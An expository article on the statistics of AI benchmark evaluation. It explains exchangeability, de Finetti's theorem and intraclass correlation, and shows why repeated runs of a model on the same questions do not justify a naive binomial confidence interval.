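# Exchangeable but not independent trials in AI evaluation, and when repeated runs of one model justify a confidence interval

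## Pass/fail trials: independent, identically distributed or exchangeable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a programming problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run a model several times on every question, score each attempt as a pass or a fail, and publish the overall share of passes with an error bar. The textbook formula for the error bar is correct if the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of passing, like repeated tosses of one coin. Benchmark attempts usually don't meet this condition, because some questions are easy for the model and others are nearly hopeless, and a fifth failure on a nearly hopeless question adds little information.

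Suppose the benchmark has N questions and the evaluator makes R runs on each, a run being one attempt by the model at one question. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so the results form a table with N rows and R columns. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran each model five times per problem under each of two prompts and submitted all 15,840 programs to the site's own judge. Each combination of model and prompt therefore has a table of 99 rows and 5 columns, or 495 results. An evaluator could average the 495 and report something like "62%, give or take 4 points". The average is fine to report however the results depend on one another, but the margin of error is right only if it accounts for that dependence.

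### The binomial standard error and its assumption

Two results are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both pass is then the product of their separate probabilities. Results are identically distributed when each has the same probability of passing. Results with both properties are called i.i.d., but results can have one property without the other. A toss of a fair coin and a toss of a bent one are independent but not identically distributed. If one result is recorded twice, the two records are identically distributed but not independent, because the second adds no information.

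The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. A result scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with pass probability p, has mean p and variance p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The covariance of two results is the probability that both pass minus the product of their separate pass probabilities. It is positive if they agree more often than independent results would, and negative if they agree less often. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The variance of the average of n results is the sum of their variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different results, divided by n².

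Independence sets every covariance to zero. With a common p, what remains is n × p(1 − p) / n², and the square root of that is the binomial standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically lands from the value it estimates. For the proportion of heads in 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, it is 0.05, and halving it takes 400 tosses. The formula behind these figures leaves out the covariances between results, so it is safe to use only if they are zero. With 500 results there are 124,750 pairs, and a modest positive covariance in a small fraction of them is enough to outweigh the 500 variances.

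*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for pass/fail scores on independently drawn questions, with the observed score in place of the unknown p. Here n is the number of questions, each answered once. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre.

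The "95%" describes the procedure. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times and computed a new interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, a long-run share called the coverage. Jerzy Neyman, who proposed the construction, insisted that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals from valid models, not of any single interval (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). People often get this wrong. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* cites a 1999 study that presented as correct the statement that an interval shows where the true mean is "likely to reside".

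For benchmarks, the words "valid models" matter more than the philosophical point. If results on the same question tend to agree and the formula ignores this, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Greenland and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear which other data "might have been observed". On a benchmark, a repetition could mean new runs on the same questions, or new runs on new questions. Results vary by different amounts in these two experiments, so one interval will not in general have 95% coverage for both.

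### Runs on one question share a success rate

Two runs on one question can agree more often than two coin tosses do, without either run affecting the other, because both depend on the same question. Miller splits the score on a question into a mean that belongs to the question and a random remainder with mean zero. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper from Anthropic, the AI company where he works, describes the mean as the average score the model would get if asked the same question an infinite number of times. For pass/fail scoring, that mean is the hidden success rate, θ, which is the probability that a run on this question passes. Nobody observes θ directly. Five passes in five runs are compatible with θ = 1 and also with θ = 0.8, which would produce five passes about a third of the time.

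Results are conditionally independent when they are independent given some further quantity, here θ. On a question with θ = 0.9, two runs both pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and someone who knows θ learns nothing about the second run from the first. For someone who doesn't know θ, a pass is evidence that the model can do the question, so it raises the probability that the next run passes. The runs are the same in both cases, so whether they are independent depends on what the probabilities are conditional on.

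Zhou and colleagues use this model for their LeetCode data, treating each problem as having a hidden success rate and its runs as independent given that rate. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. It would fail if the provider cached answers or its service drifted during the experiment, and they did not monitor for either.

A model can repeat the same mistake when it is asked the same question again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a small audit of factual errors by two models, with three more answers generated for each question. All three new answers supported the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The models often repeated a misconception in different words. With only seventeen errors the proportions are rough, but an evaluator who counted an original error and its three repeats as four independent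 failures would be overcounting.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is a weaker kind of symmetry than independence, and it fits repeated runs much better. Results are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in whatever order they are listed. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, gives the smallest useful example. If three pass/fail trials are exchangeable, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 all have the same probability. The probability of a sequence depends only on its number of passes, but the definition doesn't specify how probable two passes in three are.

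Exchangeability is still a strong restriction. Five pass/fail runs can produce 32 different sequences, so a full description of their joint behaviour takes 31 numbers (the last follows because probabilities sum to one). Under exchangeability, we need only the probability of each number of passes, from zero to five, which takes five numbers because the sixth again follows from the rest.

Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, and every exchangeable sequence is identically distributed, but neither converse holds. Suppose the first trial is a fair toss and each later trial repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. Each trial on its own passes half the time, so the trials are identically distributed. But they are not exchangeable, because the sequence 110 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while 101, with the same number of passes, has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The failure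 that matters for benchmarks is that exchangeable trials need not be independent, which is easiest to see with a coin.

*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) works through a mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Someone picks one of them with equal probability, does not reveal which, and tosses it repeatedly. Each toss has a 0.5 probability of landing heads. The probability that two given tosses both land heads is the average of 0.75² and 0.25², or 0.3125; if the tosses were independent, it would be 0.25. The covariance is therefore 0.0625 and the correlation is 0.25. This holds for every pair of tosses, adjacent or not, because the tosses have only the choice of coin in common.

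Because the tosses are correlated, earlier results help predict later ones. After h heads in n tosses, the odds that the coin is the heads-biased one are 3^(2h − n) to 1. One head makes the odds 3 to 1 and raises the probability of another head to 0.625. Five heads in a row raise it to 0.748, close to the limit of 0.75. The order of the heads and tails does not matter. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes the same set-up with urns. A fair coin secretly selects one of two urns, and each ball drawn from it with replacement gives evidence about which urn was selected. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and fails has this structure, with independent trials at a hidden rate.

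Exchangeable results can also be negatively correlated. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) uses an urn with one black ball and one white ball, both drawn without replacement. Black-then-white and white-then-black each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. They are also completely dependent, because the colour of the first ball determines the colour of the second. With five black and five white balls, the dependence is weaker. After a black ball, the chance of another black falls from 5/10 to 4/9, and the correlation between the two draws is −1/9. An evaluator who runs a random half of a benchmark to save money is also drawing questions without replacement.

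When balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of known contents, a gambler is right to believe that a colour can be "due". *Exchangeability and the Law of Maturity* (2014) finds this belief compatible with exchangeability only when the supply is finite. The reason follows from the variance formula above. If every pair among n results has the same correlation c, the variance of their average is proportional to 1 + (n − 1)c. Variance cannot be negative, so c cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which rises towards zero as n grows. The members of an infinite exchangeable sequence therefore cannot be negatively correlated, a result that also appears in *Exchangeable Variable Models* (2014). *Binomial Prediction Using the Frequent Outcome Approach* (2022) restates it and adds that the members are positively correlated when the long-run rate is itself uncertain. A model can in principle answer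 one question any number of times, so exchangeable runs on it fall under the infinite case and cannot be negatively correlated.

Suppose nobody knows how many of the urn's ten balls are black, and all eleven possibilities from none to ten are equally likely. Drawing a black ball still leaves fewer black balls for the next draw, but it also suggests that the urn held many to begin with. The second effect is larger, so the correlation between two draws is now +1/3, although the drawing procedure hasn't changed. As with runs on a question, the sign of the correlation depends partly on the mechanism and partly on what is unknown.

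Trials are not exchangeable if the probability of success depends on their position in the sequence. In *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, Yaari and Eisenmann (2011) analysed free throws from five regular seasons of the National Basketball Association, where players often take them in pairs. Players did better on the second throw of a pair in every season. In the first season, they made 71.9% of first throws and 77.0% of second throws, over 27,765 pairs. If the throws were exchangeable, as tosses of a single coin or a mixture of coins are, a miss followed by a hit would be as probable as a hit followed by a miss. Instead, a miss followed by a hit occurred in about 1,400 more pairs.

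The AI counterpart would be a model that keeps notes from one attempt to the next, or an engineer who repairs the prompt after each failure. In *From exchangeability to rational belief*, Costa lists temporal order and causal dependence among the things that commonly break exchangeability outside idealised settings. Ordinary benchmark runs mostly have neither problem. In the LeetCode experiment, the five runs on a problem were separate requests in the same batch job, and their run numbers had no relation to the order in which the provider handled them. There is therefore little reason to give 011 a different probability from 110. Poirier, writing in de Finetti's subjectivist tradition, treats exchangeability as this sort of judgement, a statement that the observer has no information to tell the trials apart.

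The free throws also show how pooling can produce the same kind of dependence as the coin. Across all players in that first season, second throws went in 78.7% of the time after a hit and 72.5% after a miss. When Yaari and Eisenmann computed the rates for each player and then averaged over players, the gap narrowed to 76.5% against 71.9%. Part of the apparent streakiness arose because a player who has just scored is more likely to be a good shooter. They confirmed this by simulating players of differing skill whose throws were independent, and the pooled throws were still correlated. They also found some correlation within individual players, which they guess reflects better and worse periods. Pooling all the runs on a benchmark has the same effect, with questions in place of players and runs in place of throws.

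### Five hundred results

The examples from here on use one made-up benchmark. Its questions come from a large population in which half have θ = 0.9 for the model under test and half have θ = 0.1. The benchmark contains 100 questions, 50 of each kind, and the evaluator runs the model five times on each, for 500 results. The base rate μ, the average success rate over all questions and runs, is 0.5, so about 250 results will be passes. The evaluator doesn't know which questions are of which kind.

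On average, this model passes as often as a fair coin lands heads, but the rows of the table don't look like fair coin tosses. Five tosses of a fair coin come out all heads or all tails one time in sixteen, so we would expect about 6 questions in 100 to have the same result on all five runs. At θ = 0.9 or 0.1, the chance is 0.59, so we would expect 59. This invented example is less extreme than real data. Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over their 16 models, 79.7% of problems had five passes or five fails. They caution that this polarisation partly reflects their choice of problems and their low temperature setting (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), so a benchmark with more questions of middling difficulty would show less of it.

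The 500 results are not exchangeable as one long list, however, because moving a result from one row to another changes the joint probability. Two results from the same row, on a question picked at random from the population, are both passes with probability 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. Two results from different rows, on questions picked separately, are both passes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The evaluator can still shuffle the runs within a row, and can shuffle whole rows if nothing is known that distinguishes the questions, without changing the joint probability.

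The pooled interval ignores the rows. It is the binomial interval with n = 500, which treats each run as a new question. Miller warns against it because several answers to the same question are not independent draws. Replacing 500 with a smaller number is right for one purpose, so evaluators need to decide first which kind of accuracy they want to estimate. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on benchmark statistics, distinguishes two things evaluators mean by accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on exactly the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score over the wider population of questions that the benchmark is taken to represent. In the example, both equal 0.5 and the same 250 passes are used to estimate them, but the uncertainty about each is different.

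How many independent observations the 500 results amount to depends on how θ varies between questions, and can also depend on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. Two extreme versions of the example show this. If every question had θ = 0.5, it would not matter which question a result came from, and the evaluator would have 500 independent tosses for estimating either accuracy. If half the questions had θ = 1 and the other half θ = 0, runs two to five would merely repeat run one. The 500 results would then be equivalent to 100 observations, one per question, for estimating accuracy on the wider population of questions. They would leave no uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark itself, because a single run on each question would already have revealed the exact score.

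## De Finetti's theorem: exchangeable trials as a mixture of coins

In the two-coin example, tossing a secretly chosen coin produced exchangeable results. De Finetti's theorem is the converse. If the order of an infinite sequence of passes and fails doesn't matter, the sequence has the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a single coin picked at random. An evaluator who accepts that runs on a question are exchangeable, and could go on indefinitely, therefore doesn't need to assume separately that a hidden success rate exists.

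De Finetti presented the result at a congress in Bologna in September 1928, when he was 22 and working at the national statistics institute in Rome. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, he never took a course in probability and came to the subject through a biologist's paper on heredity. His Bologna paper, translated into English by Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*, calls a phenomenon "random" when all sequences of n trials with h successes have the same probability. This property is now known as exchangeability. Throws of a coin always thrown in the same way are exchangeable, but a marksman's shots are not, because the marksman improves with practice and also tires, and nor are the days on which a neighbour shaves, because they come at fairly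 regular intervals.

A longer memoir followed in 1930. The best-known account is a 1937 essay based on lectures de Finetti gave in Paris in 1935. Regazzini and Bassetti (2008) point out in *The unsung de Finetti's first paper about exchangeability* that the short first paper already contained all the main results on exchangeable events and de Finetti's interpretation of them.

### The statement

An infinite sequence of results is exchangeable if every finite stretch of it is, however long. For a sequence of passes (1) and fails (0) with this property, there is exactly one probability distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every pattern of k results containing s passes has probability

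P(pattern) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(k − s) dF(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The expression θ^s (1 − θ)^(k − s) is the probability of the pattern for independent tosses of a coin with success rate θ. The integral averages this probability over all possible rates, weighted by the mixing distribution F. The probability of s passes in any order is this average times the number of orders, k! / (s!(k − s)!).

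In the made-up benchmark, F puts weight 0.5 on θ = 0.9 and weight 0.5 on θ = 0.1. The pattern 11010 on a randomly picked question has probability 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1³ × 0.9², which is 0.00405. Three passes and two fails can occur in ten orders, so the probability of three passes in five is 0.0405. The table compares this benchmark with two others that have the same base rate of 0.5. In one, every question has θ = 0.5. In the other, θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which makes every number of passes equally likely. De Finetti worked through this case in 1928.

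| Passes in five runs | θ = 0.5 on every question | θ uniform from 0 to 1 | θ = 0.1 or 0.9, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.295 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.295 |

By the formula, the probability that j runs all pass is the average of θ^j, called the j-th moment of F. Results from five runs per question therefore depend on F only through its first five moments. With one run per question, they depend only on the average of θ, so the three benchmarks in the table would produce passes and fails with the same probabilities if the questions were drawn independently. Two runs per question can distinguish the benchmarks, because the probability that both runs pass is 0.25 in the first, 0.333 in the second and 0.41 in the third.

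The theorem also lets us interpret θ as the long-run proportion of passes. Given θ, the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, so by the law of large numbers the proportion of passes converges to θ. In an exchangeable sequence, the proportion therefore always converges, but its limit is random, with distribution F. If an evaluator picks a question at random from the made-up benchmark and runs the model on it thousands of times, the proportion of passes will approach 0.9 or 0.1 rather than the base rate of 0.5.

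Benchmarks that award partial credit need a more general version of the theorem. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) recounts that De Finetti extended it to real-valued results in 1937, and that Hewitt and Savage extended it to much more general spaces in 1955. With partial credit, the hidden quantity for each question is a distribution of scores, rather than the single number that is enough for passes and fails. The general theorem can fail on sufficiently irregular mathematical spaces, but it holds for ordinary scores.

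### A proof with an urn

De Finetti's proof used characteristic functions, a tool from mathematical analysis. In 1976, Heath and Sudderth found a much simpler argument that needs little more than the idea of drawing balls from an urn. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) reproduce it in an appendix to *Unknown Quantum States*.

Take a particular pattern of k results with s passes, for instance 110. Imagine that the trials continue until there are M of them, where M is much larger than k, and let m be the number of passes among all M. Nobody knows m in advance, so the probability of the pattern is an average over its possible values:

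P(pattern) = sum over m of P(m passes in M trials) × P(pattern, given m passes in M trials).

Now use exchangeability. Once we know that there are m passes among the M trials, every arrangement of them is equally probable. The first k results therefore behave like k balls drawn without replacement from an urn with m balls marked "pass" and M − m marked "fail". For the pattern 110, the second factor is

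m/M × (m − 1)/(M − 1) × (M − m)/(M − 2).

For large M, it hardly matters whether the balls go back into the urn. With replacement, the probability of drawing the sequence 110 is (m/M)² × (1 − m/M), and the probability of a general pattern is (m/M)^s × (1 − m/M)^(k − s). If half the balls are marked "pass", the probability of drawing 110 without replacement is 0.1389 from 10 balls, 0.1263 from 100 and 0.1251 from 1,000, compared with 0.125 in each case with replacement.

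This error is at most k(k − 1)/(2M) for any pattern, whatever the value of m. The probability of picking some ball more than once in k draws with replacement is no larger than that, and if no ball comes up twice, the draws have the same probabilities as draws without replacement. So, up to an error that vanishes as M grows, the probability of the pattern is the average of f^s (1 − f)^(k − s), where f = m/M is the proportion of passes in the first M trials.

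The last step is to show that the distribution of f converges as M grows. Applied to a pattern of j passes and no fails, the last result implies that the average of f^j approaches the probability that the first j trials all pass, which doesn't depend on M. Every moment of the distribution of f therefore converges. Because f lies between 0 and 1, the distributions themselves must also converge to a single limit, F. The average of f^s (1 − f)^(k − s) then converges to its average under F, which gives the formula in the theorem. F is unique because any mixing distribution that satisfies the formula must have these same moments, and no two distributions on a bounded interval share all their moments.

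After five runs on each question in the made-up benchmark, the observed proportions have a standard deviation of 0.13 around the true rate of 0.9 or 0.1. The standard deviation falls to 0.03 after 100 runs and 0.003 after 10,000. As the number of runs grows, the histogram of proportions approaches a limit of two equally weighted spikes, at 0.1 and 0.9. If the questions covered every degree of difficulty, the limit could be a smooth curve instead.

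Only the last part of the proof needs an infinite sequence. The urn step is exact for any finite sequence, so every finite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of urns, with balls drawn without replacement. With an infinite sequence, the urns can be made arbitrarily large, and any fixed number of draws from an urn then approaches independent flips of a coin.

### The covariance of two runs

The theorem gives a short formula for the dependence between two runs on the same question. Each run passes with probability μ, the average of θ. Both pass with probability equal to the average of θ². The covariance is the second quantity minus the square of the first:

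Cov(run 1, run 2) = average of θ² − μ² = Var(θ).

In the made-up benchmark, the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. Calculating the variance of θ directly gives the same value, since θ is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.5, and 0.4² = 0.16. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, give the same identity for scores of any kind. Their proof splits the covariance into the average covariance once the hidden quantity is fixed, which is zero because the trials are then independent, and the variance of the conditional mean.

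The variance of a single result on a randomly picked question, μ(1 − μ), is the sum of the average of θ(1 − θ) and Var(θ). In the example, the total is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from randomness in individual runs and 0.16 from differences between questions. The share that comes from differences between questions, here 0.64, is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly picked question. ρ is 1/3 in the benchmark with a uniform spread of difficulty and zero in the one where every question has θ = 0.5.

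Since a variance can't be negative, the identity confirms that trials from an infinite exchangeable sequence are never negatively correlated. If their covariance is zero, then Var(θ) is zero, so θ has the same value on every question and the theorem reduces to independent tosses of one coin. Uncorrelated passes and fails from such a sequence are therefore independent, although in general two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

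Lin and colleagues suggest checking the sign of the correlation in real benchmark data, since a negative correlation would contradict infinite exchangeability. A positive correlation wouldn't establish exchangeability, though. The coin from the previous section that repeats its last result with probability 0.9 has positively correlated tosses that aren't exchangeable.

### Sequences that cannot continue

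Drawing both balls without replacement from an urn with one black ball and one white ball gives the simplest exchangeable sequence that is not a mixture of coins. If black counts as a pass, two passes never occur, so the average of θ², where θ is a coin's pass probability, would have to be zero, and every coin in the mixture would need θ = 0. Two fails never occur either, so every coin would also need θ = 1. No distribution satisfies both conditions. The theorem doesn't apply because the sequence can't be extended to even a third exchangeable draw. The first two draws always differ, so every pair among the three would have to differ, but at least two of any three results that are each 0 or 1 must be equal.

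The same problem could arise with a five-option multiple-choice question. Suppose the software makes the model pick a different option on each of five attempts, then shuffles the attempts. Exactly one attempt passes, and it is equally likely to be any of the five. The results are exchangeable with a success rate of 0.2, but the correlation between any two is −1/4. The evaluator can't describe them with a hidden success rate, because a sixth attempt of the same kind is impossible.

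If each result passes with probability 0.5, the probability that both pass can be anything from 0 to 0.5 for an exchangeable pair, but must be at least 0.25 for a mixture of coins, because the average of θ² is never less than the square of the average of θ. The two-ball urn gives 0. Drawing two balls without replacement from an urn with five black and five white balls gives 2/9, or about 0.22, which is much closer to the range for mixtures but still outside it.

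Some finite sequences do not have this problem. For example, draws from the earlier ten-ball urn of unknown contents have exactly the same probabilities as ten tosses of a coin whose θ is uniform from 0 to 1, so the correlation is +1/3 in both cases.

A short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence is close to a mixture of coins even when it isn't exactly one. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that if k pass/fail results are part of an exchangeable sequence of length n, some mixture of coins matches the probability of every event involving those k results to within 4k/n. For five results, the bound is 0.2 when n is 100 and 0.002 when n is 10,000. They also proved a bound of k(k − 1)/n, which holds for any kind of outcome and is smaller when k is below five.

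These are worst-case limits, and the gap is often much smaller. In any mixture of coins, two tosses agree at least half the time, because θ² + (1 − θ)² is never below 0.5. Two draws without replacement from an urn of n balls, half black and half white, agree less than half the time. The shortfall is 1/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.5 for two balls, 0.056 for ten and 0.0005 for a thousand. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that the rate k/n can't be improved in general. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates their result for a balanced urn, where the difference between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn sampled.

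For answers graded on a scale with c levels, the first bound becomes 2ck/n, which is less useful when the scale is fine-grained. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) gives tight bounds that don't depend on the number of possible outcomes. These bounds use relative entropy, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are.

If an evaluator samples half the questions of a fixed benchmark, k/n is 0.5 and the bound of 4k/n is 2, which is uninformative because probabilities never differ by more than 1. That evaluator should use formulas for sampling without replacement. The number of possible runs on a single question isn't limited in this way, even if the provider withdraws the model next year, because de Finetti's definition requires only that the trials be conceivable.

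### Whether θ exists

De Finetti wanted the theorem so that he could do without θ. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and that bets can measure it. *The subjective theory*, a book chapter by the philosopher Gillies, describes the procedure. Mr B names a number q for some event. Ms A then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative. Mr B pays her qS, and she pays him S if the event happens. He doesn't know which side of the bet he will be on when he names q, so he would be unwise to name anything but his real degree of belief. An "unknown probability" is a strange idea on this definition, because Mr B knows his own betting rate and there is no further probability for him not to know. Caves and colleagues, who defend a similar view in physics, call the phrase an oxymoron.

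But statisticians estimate unknown probabilities all the time, and de Finetti had to explain what they were doing. He started from judgements about observable results. Someone who considers five runs exchangeable will pay the same price for a bet on 11010 as for a bet on 01011. If that person would also consider any number of further runs exchangeable, then by the theorem all of these prices match those of someone who believes in a coin of unknown bias. The person can still use θ and F as a convenient way to organise the bets, without believing in a hidden coin. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with closing the gap between frequency and degree of belief, and with making the subjective interpretation credible to probabilists and statisticians. Acceptance took time, and de Finetti wrote in 1976 that people had once treated his work as a "blasphemous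 but harmless heresy".

De Finetti rejected unknown probabilities partly because of his view of meaning. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* quotes a passage from his 1937 essay that calls a notion meaningless until we know how to verify, in practice, some statement that uses it. His model was Einstein's definition of simultaneity by light signals. Two people can settle a bet on the next five runs by making the runs, but they can't settle a bet on θ if θ is the limit of an infinite sequence, because nobody can observe the whole sequence.

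Many people nevertheless take θ to be part of the world. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) lists the usual candidates: a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of the set-up to produce a success; a frequency in a finite population; or the limit of an infinite sequence. If θ is just a limit, θ = 1 doesn't mean that the model never fails. The paper gives the example of a sequence with several failures among its first ten results and only successes afterwards, whose limiting frequency of success is exactly 1. The limit can be 1 even with infinitely many failures, provided that they become rare enough. If θ is instead the propensity on every run, θ = 1 does mean that the model never fails, apart from events of probability zero.

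An objectivist can also question where de Finetti's judgement of exchangeability comes from. In the Bologna paper, he treated coin tosses as exchangeable because there was no causal reason for the results to come in one order more than another, and he rejected exchangeability for a marksman's shots because of training and fatigue. These are claims about mechanisms, and they can be wrong. If an observer treats the shots as exchangeable while the marksman is improving, the observer's predictions depend only on the number of hits and misses so far, so no run of data, however lopsided, can alert them to the improvement. A subjectivist would answer that anyone who suspects a trend should allow for it in their beliefs from the start. That is fair, but it means that a sensible judgement of exchangeability depends on what one knows about how the trials work.

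Caves and colleagues use roulette to argue that probabilities are subjective. A player with no special information gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. Another player measures the ball's position and speed just after launch and can predict better. Caves and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask which player has the true probability. With sufficiently exact measurements, Newtonian mechanics would predict the winning number with certainty, and the only probabilities would be 0 and 1.

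The dispute makes less difference in practice as results accumulate. De Finetti proved in 1928 that after many trials with frequency f, the updated mixing distribution concentrates near f, provided the original distribution gave some weight to values around f. Suppose two evaluators agree that a question's θ is either 0.9 or 0.1, but one gives 0.9 a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. Five straight passes multiply each evaluator's odds on 0.9 by 9⁵, or 59,049, which makes both more than 99.9% sure of it. A believer in propensities will say that they have discovered the true rate, while de Finetti would say only that their predictions now agree.

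We can't tell from exchangeable results alone whether θ is a real feature of the process that produced them; we have to look at the process itself. In a Pólya urn, for example, we return each ball we draw along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, the draws have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with uniformly distributed θ, but the urn has no fixed success rate when the drawing starts.

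### The pass probability of a language model

With a language model, we can look. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, its weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine a score for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token accordingly. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a pass is the sum of these products over all the answers that the scoring rule accepts:

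θ = sum over passing answers of P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, anyone with access to the weights can compute θ without sampling any answers. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.7 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.1 to C, and A is correct. Then θ is 0.7. If the evaluator halves the temperature, the software squares each probability and rescales them to sum to one, so θ becomes 0.49/0.54, or about 0.91. As the temperature approaches zero, θ approaches 1. The weights stay the same throughout, so θ depends on the prompt, sampling rule and scoring rule as well as the weights.

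Nobody can carry out the sum for a long answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. But θ is still a definite number, unknown like a very distant digit of π, and repeated runs are a practical way to approximate it. This is a strong case for the objective reading, because "unknown probability" has a plain meaning here that can be defined without an infinite sequence of runs. It would also pass de Finetti's own test of meaning, at least for short answers, where a bet on θ is easy to settle.

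A subjectivist can reply with the roulette argument. Software usually picks tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which is deterministic once given a starting number called the seed. Someone who knows the seed and can reproduce the computation exactly can work out in advance whether a run will pass, so for that person the probability is 0 or 1. The model's arithmetic gives θ, but treating θ as the probability of a pass requires a further judgement that the seed carries no usable information about the result. An evaluator could avoid the seed by taking random numbers from a quantum device, but Caves and colleagues would still not accept an objective probability, because they regard even quantum probabilities as states of knowledge.

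The reply is correct about prediction, but it doesn't eliminate θ. Suppose the seed is a 32-bit number, so there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and the model passes on some fraction of them. If the generator works as designed, that fraction will be very close to the θ in the formula. This fraction is a frequency in a finite population, one of the objective candidates that Wagenmakers and colleagues list. An evaluator who makes five runs with different random seeds is drawing five balls without replacement from an urn of 4.3 billion. By the second bound from Diaconis and Freedman, the results differ from a mixture of coins by at most about five parts in a billion.

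A confidence interval can have 95% coverage only if there is a true value for it to contain. De Finetti would have objected to assuming such a value for a coin or a horse race. But a true value does exist for a language model with fixed weights, prompt, sampling rule and scoring rule, so two evaluators with quite different beliefs about a question are trying to estimate the same number.

De Finetti's reading of the mixing distribution is still the natural one when the evaluator has a single question in mind. If that question has θ = 0.9 but the evaluator considers 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely, the variance of θ is 0.16. This variance reflects the evaluator's uncertainty and shrinks as results come in. Over the whole population of questions, the mixing distribution is a fact about the model and the questions. If half the questions have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.1, the variance is again 0.16,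 but it measures how much the questions differ, and more runs will not change it.

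## How a hidden success rate makes results predictable beyond the base rate

Suppose an evaluator picks a question at random from the made-up benchmark, and the model passes it on the first run. Half the questions have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.1, so nine passes in ten come from questions with θ = 0.9. A second run on the same question will therefore pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, even though the base rate is 0.5. If the first run had failed, the probability would be 0.18.

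The same reasoning works for any record of runs and any mixing distribution. The probability that the next run passes, given s passes in the first n, is the probability of the record followed by a pass, divided by the probability of the record alone. De Finetti's theorem gives both:

P(next run passes | s passes in n runs) = E[θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n − s)] / E[θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s)],

where E is the average over the mixing distribution. After two passes in the example, the forecast is 0.365/0.41, or 0.89. A third pass raises it to 0.899, and no streak can lift it above 0.9, because no question has a higher success rate than that. One pass and one fail, in either order, bring it back to 0.5.

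After a single run, the forecast depends only on the result, the base rate μ and the intraclass correlation ρ. A pass raises it from μ to μ + ρ(1 − μ), and a fail lowers it to μ − ρμ. So one result moves the forecast a fraction ρ of the way toward 1 after a pass or toward 0 after a fail, here 64%.

We can measure the benefit of seeing earlier runs by the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, scored 1 or 0. An evaluator who always forecasts 0.5 has an average squared gap of 0.25. Seeing one earlier run on the same question lowers it to 0.148, and seeing two lowers it to 0.125. Knowing θ exactly would lower it only to 0.09, because individual runs are random. The first run therefore gives 64% of the improvement that knowing θ would give, and the second adds only another 14%.

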